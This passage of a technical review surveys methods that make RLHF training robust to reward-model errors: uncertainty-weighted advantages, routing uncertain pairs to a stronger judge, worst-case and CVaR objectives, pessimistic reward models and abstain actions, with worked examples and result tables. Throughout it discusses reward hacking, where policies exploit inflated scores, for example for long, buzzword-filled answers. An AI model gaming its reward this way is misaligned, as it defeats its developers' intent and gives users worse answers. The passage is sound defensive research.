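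The same researchers also trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B with three language models as judges. The chance of ending below the reference fell in all six combinations, by between 5 and 29 percentage points. These runs are weak evidence about real reward-model errors. Each judge gave a range for how people would rate a text, the training reward was a random number from that range, and the "true" reward was its midpoint, so the errors were independent and centred on the truth by construction. The learning rate for Qwen was about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so small that those policies can hardly have changed.

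Banerjee and colleagues ran a more demanding test, using PPO with an ensemble of 20 reward models. They divided the centred reward by its variance, kept the ordinary KL constraint, and evaluated the results with a separate reward model trained on human preferences. The table shows the estimated chance that the trained policy was worse than the reference policy, under the tightest and loosest limits on how far it could move from the reference.

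| Reward used in training | Pythia-1.4B, tight limit | Pythia-1.4B, loose limit | Qwen2.5-7B, tight limit | Qwen2.5-7B, loose limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.5% | 37.8% | 27.7% | 64.3% |
| Mean − 0.1 · variance | 15.7% | 37.2% | 26.7% | 62.3% |
| Centred mean divided by variance | 14.8% | 24.7% | 7.0% | 4.7% |

The advantage on Qwen is large, but it doesn't show that penalties work worse in general. The penalty was tested at only one setting, λ = 0.1, which was too weak to make much difference here. The measure also ignores the size of gains and losses, so a policy that improves slightly but reliably scores very well.

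### UARM: a weight for each sampled answer

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and compares their scores. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Because the mean and standard deviation depend on every score in the group, one wrong score affects the advantages of all the answers.

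*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, from June 2026, illustrates this with four answers to a request for a brief and practical tip. The reward model gives 8 to a concise, useful answer and 20 to a bad one that is long and full of bold text and repeated buzzwords. The 20 raises the group's mean to 9 and its standard deviation to about 6.6. The useful answer's advantage is then −0.15 and the bad answer's is +1.66, so training discourages the useful answer and strongly encourages the bad one.

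The paper's method, UARM, starts with a reward model that predicts quantiles for an answer's rating. The median serves as the reward, and the quantiles divide the range of possible ratings into bands of equal probability. UARM then uses conformal prediction, which relies on errors on held-out data, to set the width of a prediction interval. For each held-out answer, it finds how many adjacent bands the narrowest possible block must contain to include the actual rating. It chooses the number that covers 90% of the held-out ratings and uses it for every new answer. With 20 bands, an ideal model would need 18, while an overconfident one might need 19.

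The width of the interval gives a noise variance nᵢ² for each answer i. UARM subtracts the group's average noise variance from the observed variance of its scores to estimate the signal variance s², the part that reflects real differences in quality. The new advantage is:

Aᵢ = [s² / (s² + nᵢ²)] · (rᵢ − mean) / s

Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the bad answer and 1 for each of the others. The observed variance is about 44 and the average noise variance is 25.75, so s² is about 18. The bad answer's weight is 0.15, and its advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. But the useful answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because UARM still subtracts the unweighted mean of 9 and now divides by a smaller number. Using the weights to compute the mean as well would lower it to about 6.1 and make the useful answer's advantage positive.

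If the average noise variance is larger than the observed variance, s² is set to almost zero and every advantage in the group nearly vanishes. This is a sensible way to drop a prompt whose scores are mostly noise, but it happens too often because UARM overestimates the noise when converting from interval width. A 90% interval of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide, but UARM divides the width by 1.645, which doubles the estimated standard deviation and quadruples the noise variance.

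UARM's published results cover only prediction. For each method, the table shows R², the share of the variation in ratings that the model explained, on the half of the test answers to which the method assigned the lowest uncertainty.

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
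| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM came first on all three datasets, though its lead over the best competitor was small. The abstract says that the method reduces reward hacking, but the experiments did not include policy training, and the paper leaves broader tests of training to future work.

The intervals' guarantee also weakens during training. Coverage of 90% holds on average if new answers come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Suppose coverage is 95% for ordinary answers and 45% for an unusual kind that makes up a tenth of the held-out data, which averages to 90%. If training shifts the policy until half its answers are of the unusual kind, coverage falls to 70%. The paper's stronger guarantee, which covers each kind of answer separately, holds only as the held-out set grows very large. It also requires accurate quantiles and ratings with a single peak, so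 it fails when raters split into two opposed groups.

UARM's intervals describe the spread of ratings, so they mainly measure rater disagreement. An unfamiliar exploit may therefore get a narrow interval. To reduce the influence of unfamiliar answers, a developer could use the same weighting formula with the variance from an ensemble or a Bayesian linear head.

### Weighting by how easily an update could reverse

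Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base the weight on the sign of the advantage, which determines whether training encourages or discourages an answer. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse that sign. They use a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

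If the weights in that layer change by a vector of length τ, the advantage changes by at most τ times the distance between the answer's embedding h and the group's average embedding. The smallest change that can reverse the sign is therefore:

Δ = |advantage| / ‖h − average h‖

SignCert-PO multiplies each answer's advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two answers have advantages of 2 and 0.2, and both are at a distance of 4 from the average embedding. Dividing advantage by distance gives Δ values of 0.5 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.8 and −1, so the first advantage shrinks to 1.6 and the second becomes −0.2. Ono and colleagues choose ε for each batch so that a set fraction of answers gets negative weights. A more cautious developer could replace negative weights with zero, which would drop those answers.

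The method needs neither an ensemble nor the reward model's training data, and it adds almost no computing time. But without that data, it does not account for how well the comparisons cover each direction in the embedding. This is like replacing the matrix H, which measures that coverage in the formula for the Bayesian linear head, with the identity matrix. The method can therefore give a high weight to an unfamiliar exploit with a large advantage.

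In tests, a larger model compared the trained policies' answers with human-written ones. The table gives the policies' win rates.

| Task and policy | No weighting | Ensemble variance penalty | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
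| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The gains were largest where the unweighted policy did badly. The penalty used three smaller reward models to keep the total size equal. This put it at a disadvantage, although larger ones did not help it in the Pythia 1B test. The researchers chose every method's settings by the evaluator's win rate, which a developer without such an evaluator could not do. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, and with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the evaluator's score collapsed with or without the weights. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that one large error can shift the group's mean and reverse the signs of other advantages, as in the four-answer example.

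### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Weighting limits the damage from an uncertain score but adds no information about which answer is better. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, get that information from DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that reasons at length before giving a judgment. It is too slow to judge every pair of answers during training, so they send it only the pairs for which their reward model's scores are uncertain.

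Their reward model reads a prompt with two answers and predicts the difference between the rewards, which avoids the problem of arbitrary constants. It also produces an uncertainty u that grows with the pair's distance from the training data, using a formula much like that of the Bayesian linear head. The routing rule is:

- If u is at or below a threshold, use the reward model's predicted difference.
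- If u is above the threshold, use the judge's verdict.

The judge can pick either answer or declare a tie. A tie counts as a difference of zero, and a win counts as a preference probability close to 1. If that probability were 95%, the winner would lead by 2.9 points. An answer's advantage is its average difference from the other answers in its group, so one advantage can combine the reward model's predictions with the judge's verdicts.

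Xu and colleagues route only on reward uncertainty, because a stronger judge cannot settle rater disagreement but may well choose correctly between unfamiliar answers. They compared this rule with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. On RewardBench, a test set of 2,985 pairs, the results were:

| Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs | Time, uncertain pairs | Time, random pairs |
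|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |

The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but sending it those pairs was still more efficient than sending random ones. Routing by uncertainty reached 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while random routing needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1%. On RM-Bench, a harder test set, sending the judge about 44% of the pairs based on uncertainty raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for random routing.

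The benefit for trained policies was smaller. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts, with four answers to each, and measured its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. The win rate was 28.1% without the judge and 29.8% when the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs (21,363 calls) went to the judge. Sending a similar number of random pairs gave 28.5%. Sending about 6.5% of pairs at random gave 26.5%, which is worse than not using the judge. That drop may be chance variation between runs, or the judge's fixed-size verdicts may combine badly with the reward model's graded predictions. In either case, the 1.7-point gain from sending uncertain pairs is weak evidence of a benefit.

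Routing also misses errors that the reward model makes with confidence. If the preference data taught it to favour long answers, pairs of long and short answers will resemble its training data and rarely reach the judge. A developer can check for this by also sending the judge a small random sample of the pairs that the reward model scores confidently. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the judge's verdicts to the reward model's training data, which would reduce the need to route similar pairs again.

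The training system controls when to consult the judge, and the policy is trained only on the resulting advantages. The policy cannot request a judgment, incurs no penalty when the judge is consulted, and gets no signal that a score was uncertain. Routing can therefore improve the policy's answers, but teaching it to ask for help after deployment requires a different kind of training.

### Choosing what to do with an uncertain sample

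A penalty is the right choice when an uncertain answer could do serious harm. Weighting cannot make such an answer rarer, so if the reference model writes it 2% of the time, a weight of zero leaves it at about 2%. A penalty is also better when the reward model tends to overrate uncertain answers. A developer can check for this by having people judge a few hundred of the policy's most uncertain answers and comparing their judgements with the reward model's. The developer needs to repeat the check during training, because optimization favours answers that the reward model overrates.

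Down-weighting suits reward estimates that are too low about as often as they are too high, especially when the reference model is already good and the main aim is to avoid making it worse. It also preserves unusual answers that might be valuable. The weights should apply to the group's mean as well as the individual advantages.

If a sample's score is too unreliable to use even with a small weight, a developer should drop the sample before computing the group's mean. In the four-answer example, removing the score of 20 lowers the mean from 9 to about 5.3 and gives the useful answer a positive advantage. If the scores for a prompt's answers differ by no more than their noise, the developer can skip the prompt for that update.

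Sending uncertain pairs to a judge is worthwhile where the judge is clearly more accurate than the reward model. In Xu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.7% on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs, compared with 59.5% for the reward model, but it was no better on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs. A developer with a limited budget should therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of prompt, and use weights or penalties for the uncertain pairs they don't send to the judge.

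## Optimizing the whole policy against several plausible reward functions

Penalties and weights use the uncertainty about each answer's reward separately, but a policy's overall result also depends on whether reward errors in different answers tend to occur together. A developer can account for this by training the whole policy to do well under the few plausible reward functions that score it lowest.

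### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, fit the human comparisons equally well, but R₁ favours long answers and R₂ favours short ones. The policy faces two equally common prompts. For each, it can write an ordinary answer, which both functions score at 5, or an unusual answer, which one function scores at 10 and the other at 2. Each unusual answer has a mean reward of 6 and a standard deviation of 4. Subtracting half a standard deviation leaves 4, which is less than the ordinary answer's 5, so a policy trained with that penalty writes ordinary answers to both prompts.

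Whether this caution makes sense depends on what the unusual answers have in common. Each table cell gives the policy's average reward over the two prompts, first under R₁, then under R₂.

| Policy | First unusual answer long, second short | Both unusual answers long |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers to both prompts | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Unusual answer to the first prompt only | 7.5, 3.5 | 7.5, 3.5 |
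| Unusual answers to both prompts | 6, 6 | 10, 2 |

If one unusual answer is long and the other short, the errors cancel, and writing both earns 6 whichever function is right. If both are long, the errors have the same cause, and the policy earns either 10 or 2. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs a joint distribution, which records the rewards that each plausible function gives to all the answers. An ensemble provides one if the developer records which model gave each score. Reducing each answer's scores to a mean and a spread discards this information. The entropic formula of Hahami and colleagues also discards it, because its adversary chooses a separate distribution for each answer.

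The set of plausible functions must also link scores across prompts. If it allowed every combination of scores, it would include a function that gives 2 to both unusual answers, even when one is long and the other short. Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that when a set limits the errors for each prompt separately, optimizing a fully flexible policy splits into a separate problem for each prompt. Linking the errors reduces unnecessary caution. In *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023), Gadot, Derman and colleagues found that policies trained against linked errors were less conservative than those trained against errors chosen independently for each state.

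Cancellation across prompts protects the total reward but not individual answers. In the example, if R₁ is right, the person who sent the second prompt gets an answer worth 2. A per-answer penalty is therefore still the better safeguard against outcomes that are unacceptable even once.

Arbitrary constants in the scores can also make one reward function look like the worst case for every policy. Subtracting each function's score for a fixed reference policy cancels these constants.

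### BROIL: balancing the average and the worst cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed an objective, BROIL, for agents that learn rewards from demonstrations. They argued that maximizing the average reward can make an agent reckless, while preparing only for the worst case can produce a car that never merges onto a busy highway. BROIL combines the two:

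maximize w · E[ρ(π, R)] + (1 − w) · CVaR_q[ρ(π, R)]

Here ρ(π, R) is the expected total reward, or return, of policy π under the reward function R. E is the average over the posterior, the distribution over reward functions given the demonstrations. CVaR_q is the average return over the worst fraction q of that distribution. The weight w ranges from 0 (CVaR alone) to 1 (the average alone).

In the two-prompt example with q = 50%, CVaR is the lower of the two results. If both unusual answers are long, writing them scores 6w + 2(1 − w), which beats 5 only when w is above 0.75. If the errors cancel, writing the unusual answers scores 6 at every w.

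To optimize this objective, Brown and colleagues use an equivalent definition of CVaR:

CVaR_q[X] = max over σ of { σ − E[max(σ − X, 0)] / q }

In a small problem with known dynamics, a developer can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The policy's return under any reward function is linear in these frequencies, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the best policy. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

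One example is a factory that must decide, at each of four stages of a machine's ageing, whether to replace parts. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a growing chance of a very high cost. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and q = 1%, the policy with the best average never replaced parts. The policy with the best CVaR sometimes replaced them at the second and third stages and always did at the fourth. Intermediate weights lowered the average return slightly and improved CVaR a lot.

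BROIL can also measure each return relative to the demonstrator's. In a grid of white and red cells, the demonstrator used only white ones, which left the penalty for red cells uncertain. With w = 0, the policy that maximized CVaR of its own return took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might carry a high penalty too. The policy that maximized CVaR relative to the demonstrator avoided red cells. The demonstrator had also incurred the penalty for white cells, so comparing the two returns cancelled much of the uncertainty about that penalty.

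### The policy-gradient version

A linear program cannot handle continuous actions or unknown dynamics. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore adapted the objective to ordinary reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, PG-BROIL, repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect rollouts, which are complete records of its behaviour in the task.
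2. Score every rollout under every sampled reward function, and average the scores to estimate the policy's return vᵢ under each function i.
3. Try each vᵢ as σ in the CVaR formula and keep the best. The functions with vᵢ ≤ σ form the worst fraction.
4. Calculate each action's advantage under every function, and add the advantages using the weights below.
5. Update the policy to make actions with a positive total more probable.

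A reward function with probability pᵢ gets weight pᵢ · (w + (1 − w)/q) if it is in the worst fraction and pᵢ · w otherwise. With five equally likely functions, q = 20% and w = 0.5, the function under which the policy does worst gets a weight of 0.6, and each of the others gets 0.1. If an update makes the policy do worst under a different function, the large weight moves to that one. The method needs more reward calculations than standard training but no extra rollouts.

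A developer with a small ensemble should check that the weights add up to 1. With five models and q = 10%, the published formula gives the worst model a weight of 1.1 instead of the correct 0.6, because each model accounts for 20% of the probability, which is more than q. The error shifts the balance towards the worst case even though w has not changed.

Javed and colleagues tested PG-BROIL on a simulated robot that should collect trash in a white area and stay out of the gray area around it. The robot learned from three comparisons between demonstrations, and many reward functions could explain those comparisons. The table gives averages over ten training runs, each tested on 100 episodes of 100 steps.

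| Training objective | Pieces of trash collected | Steps in the gray area |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Posterior mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| CVaR over episodes, one reward function | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| PG-BROIL (w = 0.8, q = 5%) | 8.4 | 0.1 |

The posterior mean gave roughly equal weight to collecting trash and to being in the white area, so a robot could earn plenty of reward by staying there. Many of the plausible reward functions penalized being in the white area, and PG-BROIL's policy also had to earn reward under those. The third row, like *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, applies CVaR to variation in outcomes, which doesn't protect against a mistaken reward function.

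The comparison may overstate the benefit of hedging. Trash appeared inside the white area, so a policy perfectly optimized for the posterior mean would also have collected it. Some of the gap probably exists because PG-BROIL's objective is easier to optimize. Javed and colleagues also reported results for the best of several values of w.

A second experiment isolates reward uncertainty better. A robot arm learned from demonstrations that never entered a certain region, so the plausible rewards for entering it ranged from negative to positive, with a positive mean. The policy trained on the posterior mean reward spent 13.5 of 200 steps in that region, compared with 1.7 for the PG-BROIL policy. Both policies spent similar amounts of time at the target.

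Training became unstable when w was close to zero. In a navigation task, crossing rough ground earned a 5-point bonus on average but carried a 5% chance of a 500-point penalty. A policy trained on CVaR alone had a lower average return and a lower CVaR than one trained with w = 0.2. Javed and colleagues suspect that the instability comes from abrupt changes in which reward functions count as the worst, although the smoother entropic risk measure gave similar results.

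### AdvPO: the worst reward function in a confidence region

To avoid the cost of a full ensemble, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, vary only the last layer of one reward model. That layer multiplies an answer's embedding e by a list of weights φ. The method, AdvPO, trains the policy against the worst φ in a region around the fitted weights φ̂:

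max over π, min over φ of { E[φ · e(x, y)] − E[φ · e(x, y_ref)] − β · KL }

subject to (φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂) ≤ b²

The answers y come from the policy, and y_ref is a reference answer to the same prompt. M summarizes the embeddings in the preference data, so the region is narrow in directions that the data cover well. The number b sets the region's size.

The inner minimum has an exact solution. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's answers minus that of the reference answers. Before the KL penalty, the policy's worst-case lead over the reference answers is:

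φ̂ · g − b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

AdvPO's deduction depends on the uncertainty of the average difference g, whereas a per-answer rule averages the uncertainties of the individual answers. Suppose one unusual answer lies one unit above its reference answer along the length direction, and another lies one unit below. Their average difference is zero, so AdvPO deducts nothing for length, while a per-answer rule penalizes both. If both lie one unit above, the two deductions are equal. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for the same b, AdvPO's deduction is never larger than the per-answer rule's. A smaller deduction is an advantage only if real errors cancel as the linear model predicts.

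M can also make the region too narrow, because it adds up the embeddings of individual answers rather than the differences between compared answers. If every answer in the data is polite, politeness counts as well covered under M, even though the comparisons can't be used to tell how much politeness is worth.

The reference answers cancel arbitrary constants in the reward and make the policy less conservative. A policy that matches their average embedding has a worst-case lead of zero over them, so training favours changes whose estimated gain exceeds their uncertainty. Without reference answers, AdvPO also penalizes uncertainty that comes from the prompt, which the policy cannot avoid. The experiments used the human-preferred answers from the dataset as references.

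Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B policies on human preferences and compared the policies' answers on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 summary prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and people decided the cases where its two judgments disagreed or it declared a tie. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost.

| Opponent | Dialogue: won, lost | Summaries: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0%, 20.0% | 75%, 18% |
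| PPO with reference answers | 35.5%, 25.0% | 55%, 39% |
| Per-answer penalty, same uncertainty estimate | 36.0%, 24.5% | 67%, 30% |
| Per-answer penalty, three smaller reward models | 43.0%, 30.5% | 77%, 20% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5%, 30.5% | 74%, 17% |

On summaries, AdvPO beat its own version without reference answers by 57 points, the same margin as against PPO, so the reference answers account for much of its success there. The comparison with PPO plus reference answers is the best test of the worst-case step. In that comparison, AdvPO led by 16 points on summaries (standard error about 10) and by 10.5 points on dialogue (standard error about 5), which suggests that the step has a real but modest benefit.

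### PET: making the reward model itself pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do without an uncertainty estimate. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), gives an existing reward model further training before the policy uses it. The objective is:

minimize over r: V_r(best-of-N using r) − V_r(reference policy) + β · L(r)

V_r is a policy's average score under the reward model r, L(r) is the usual loss on the human comparisons, and β sets how strongly those comparisons constrain the reward model. In each round, the system picks an answer to a prompt by best-of-64 sampling. Training then lowers that answer's score relative to the reference policy's answer, while keeping the reward model's predictions of the human comparisons accurate. Lowering the score increases the loss if the comparisons strongly support a high score, but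 has little effect on the loss if they provide little evidence about the answer.

The researchers used one-billion-parameter models to write summaries, and a larger language model compared these summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the win rate for each policy trained with PPO, followed by its KL divergence from the reference policy.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
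|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2%, KL 9.2 | 7.2%, KL 192.6 |
| After PET | 36.0%, KL 11.6 | 40.8%, KL 114.0 |

PET prevented the collapse that normally follows removal of the KL penalty, but its best win rate was only 0.6 points higher than that of ordinary PPO with the penalty. The gain was larger on a task where the model continued film reviews in a positive tone and the true reward was known. PET without the penalty scored 98.3 on this task, and ordinary PPO with the penalty scored 91.8.

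The theoretical guarantee does not explain the summary result, because it covers only best-of-N policies and assumes that some setting of the reward model's weights gives the true reward. Best-of-64 sampling moves at most about 3.2 units of KL divergence from the model that writes the samples, while the PPO policy moved 114 units from the reference policy, so PET had never tested the reward model on answers selected as strongly as PPO's. A developer who removes the KL penalty still needs a separate evaluator.

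### VPO: choosing optimism or pessimism with a sign

Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) builds optimism or pessimism into direct preference optimization. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, start by changing how they fit the reward function:

minimize over r: L(r) − s · α · J*(r)

L(r) is again the loss on the comparisons. J*(r) is the highest value of the KL-penalized objective any policy could achieve if r were the true reward. With s = −1, fitting favours reward functions with a lower J*(r), which suits a fixed dataset. With s = +1, it favours those with a higher J*(r). Like a bonus for uncertainty, this suits training that keeps collecting judgements. The coefficient α sets the strength of the preference.

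Adding a constant to r would raise J*(r) without changing L(r), so Cen and colleagues require the average reward of some chosen calibration answers to be zero. This also makes J*(r) easy to compute. As in direct preference optimization, r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z for the ideal policy, and J*(r) is the average of β log Z. Averaging the equation over the calibration answers makes the left side zero, so J*(r) equals the average of −β log(π/π_ref) over those answers. Because π_ref is fixed, training only needs to minimize:

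direct preference optimization loss + s · α · β · E_cal[log π(y|x)]

E_cal is the average over calibration answers. The pessimistic version makes these answers more probable, while the optimistic version makes them less probable and pushes the policy to try others. Cen and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy maximizes the worst-case value of J(r, π) + L(r)/α over all reward functions r, where J(r, π) is the policy's KL-penalized value under r. The L(r)/α term raises this sum for reward functions that contradict the comparisons, so they are less likely to be the worst case. The same r applies to every prompt, so VPO protects the policy's total value across prompts.

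To test the pessimistic version, the researchers trained three language models on 3,357 comparisons built from multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy declined as training continued under direct preference optimization but held steady under VPO. Pessimism may not explain the difference, because if a developer uses the dataset's preferred answers as the calibration answers, the extra term is ordinary supervised training on good answers, which could help on its own.

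During training, the optimistic version wrote summaries and received new judgements of them from another language model. Its win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than that of online direct preference optimization. When the two methods were compared directly after training, the optimistic version won about 45% of the time and lost 41%.

### Timidity and the choice of reward functions

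Worst-case training can be too cautious to be useful. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a policy trained on its worst-case reward reached a peak score of 0.79 on a separate "gold" reward model, while PPO and GRPO, neither of which had protection against reward errors, reached 1.20 and 1.27. BROIL reduces this caution by including the average reward in its objective. Wang and colleagues instead minimize worst-case regret, the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward any policy could earn under the same reward function. This method reached 1.43.

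When both unusual answers are long, the two-prompt example shows how maximizing worst-case reward differs from minimizing worst-case regret. A policy that maximizes worst-case reward always writes ordinary answers, because their worst-case reward is 5 and that of unusual answers is 2. Its regret is 5 if R₁ is right, since it could have received 10. Always writing unusual answers has a regret of 3 if R₂ is right. The lowest worst-case regret, about 1.9, comes from writing unusual answers 62.5% of the time. Adding a constant to either reward function doesn't change these regrets, because each is the difference between two rewards from the same function.

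But minimizing regret gives more influence to a reward function that greatly overrates an answer. If R₁ scored the unusual answers at 100, the same calculation would have the policy write them 97% of the time, even if R₁ were wrong. Minimizing regret is therefore risky when the main concern is that the policy will exploit an inflated score.

Worst-case training also protects only against the reward functions in its set. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every reward function that has a given correlation with the training reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Their method maximizes a lower bound on the true improvement over the reference policy. The bound holds only if the true reward is in the set and the policy avoids situations that the reference policy never reaches. They found no principled way to choose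 the correlation, and their search selected values from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the task.

A broad set of plausible reward functions can make a policy overcautious. One proposed remedy is to narrow the set to weighted sums of known features, such as commute time and acceleration in traffic control. This improved worst-case performance within the narrower set. When the evaluation used features that were missing from training, the policy trained on the narrower set lost much of its advantage, while the performance of the one trained on the broader set changed little. Developers should therefore narrow the set only when they have reliable knowledge about the true reward.

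An ensemble covers a particularly narrow set of reward functions, so worst-case training and CVaR still miss any error that all its models share, such as overrating lists. AdvPO covers a continuous range of last-layer weights, but it also fails if the embedding doesn't capture the relevant flaw. PET and VPO can search all the reward functions their networks can represent, so they may find one that scores lists lower, even if an ensemble trained from five random seeds contains none. Neither method corrects a bias in the human judgements themselves, because a reward function without that bias would fit the comparisons less well.

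If every available answer does badly under some plausible reward function, a policy trained for the worst case can only choose the least harmful answer, even when the set of reward functions is well chosen. So k-of-N training, which optimizes a policy for the worst k of N sampled reward functions, is most useful when the policy can also ask for help.

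## Adding an abstain or help action with a known payoff

The developer sets the abstain action's payoff in advance, so it is the same under every plausible reward function. Abstaining is therefore a safe alternative when all of the policy's answers might be bad.

### The abstention threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining earns a points. An answer that has probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so answering beats abstaining only when:

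p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point. In a trivia quiz where a wrong answer loses 1 point (c = 1) and abstaining earns nothing (a = 0), the threshold is 50%. For a medical question, a wrong answer might lose 9 points and passing the question to a doctor might earn 0.5, which raises the threshold to 95%. If the policy's answer has a 92% chance of being right, answering earns only 0.92 − 9 × 0.08 = 0.2 on average, less than the 0.5 from passing the question on, so the policy should pass it on.

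This rule compares two averages, so it needs no risk aversion, and the spread of the plausible rewards still has no effect. Their overall level now matters, however. If doubt lowers every answer's expected reward equally, the ranking of the answers stays the same, but abstaining can become the best choice.

Risk aversion helps when the estimate of p is itself too high, as it often is for inputs unlike the training data.

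### Asking for help with unfamiliar images

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) tested a help action with uncertain reward functions. The policy received an image and chose among eleven actions. Ten actions each named a digit and earned 1 if the digit was right and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, asking for help, always earned 0.25. The training images were 60,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the test images included clothing and letters.

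With these payoffs, the threshold is 25%. Someone who saw a picture of a boot and gave each of the ten digits a 10% chance would ask for help. A neural network trained only on digits can instead predict a high reward for calling the boot an 8. A greedy policy, which took the action that a single network predicted would earn the highest reward, asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing images.

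To represent their uncertainty about the reward, the researchers trained an ensemble of 2,000 networks. The networks agreed about digits and about the payoff for help, but often disagreed about clothing. The researchers then used k-of-N training, a method from 2012 that repeats four steps:

1. Sample N of the networks.
2. Calculate the policy's average reward under each one.
3. Keep the k networks under which the policy does worst.
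4. Make the actions that would have earned more under those k networks more probable.

The most cautious version, 1-of-20, ran for 100 rounds and so used all 2,000 networks. When N is large, the method approximates CVaR over the worst fraction k/N of the reward functions. Setting k equal to N gives the ordinary average.

A simplified case shows why 1-of-20 training leads to requests for help. Suppose 80% of the networks predict a reward of 1 for calling a handbag an 8, and the rest predict 0. The average is 0.8, well above the 0.25 for asking for help, so a policy that maximizes the average says 8. Under 1-of-20 training, saying 8 earns a reward only if all 20 sampled networks predict 1, which happens about 1% of the time. Asking for help is better unless more than about 93% of the networks predict a reward of 1 for saying 8.

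When the researchers computed a policy for one image at a time, 1-of-20 took the help action on 89% of the clothing images and 68% of the letters. Most of the other letters looked like digits, such as o, s and l. It took the help action on only 2% of ordinary test digits.

When the researchers computed the policy for all the clothing images together, it was much less cautious and asked for help on 29% of them. The worst network was then the one with the lowest average over the whole set, so errors on different images partly cancelled, as in the two-prompt example.

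In another version, help was sometimes unavailable. A signal in the input indicated whether asking would earn 0.05 or lose about 1.2, and wrong guesses lost less for low digits than for high ones. On images of clothing, the cautious policies often asked for help when it was available and never when it was not, choosing lower digits instead. On familiar images, this caution led to fewer correct answers. When help was available and images were given one at a time, 1-of-20 named 84.1% of the test digits correctly and asked for help on 10.4%, while the policy trained on the average of ten networks named 99.3% correctly.

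The method failed when the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits. The networks had not learned that asking for help always gives the same reward, so more risk aversion did not produce more requests for help. With 10% of the digits, the networks were cautious again, even more so than with the full dataset. A developer can avoid this failure by writing the reward for help into the training code instead of having the networks learn it.

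The last task was a simple driving game with no help action. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches, and driving fast on the road earned more reward. The researchers then put obstacles on the road. Policies trained on the average reward almost always drove at full speed, while the cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some of the networks had generalized the penalty for hitting obstacles from the ditches to the road, and k-of-N training gave those networks more influence.

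Mohammedalamen and colleagues computed each policy directly on the new images, using the ensemble. Their method stores separate action probabilities for every image, so a policy computed on digits has no entry for a boot. They did not train a policy on digits, freeze it and then show it clothing. The 89% figure therefore applies to a system that can consult its reward models and recompute its policy for each new input, and most deployed language models do not work that way.

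### Doubt about the answer and doubt about what people want

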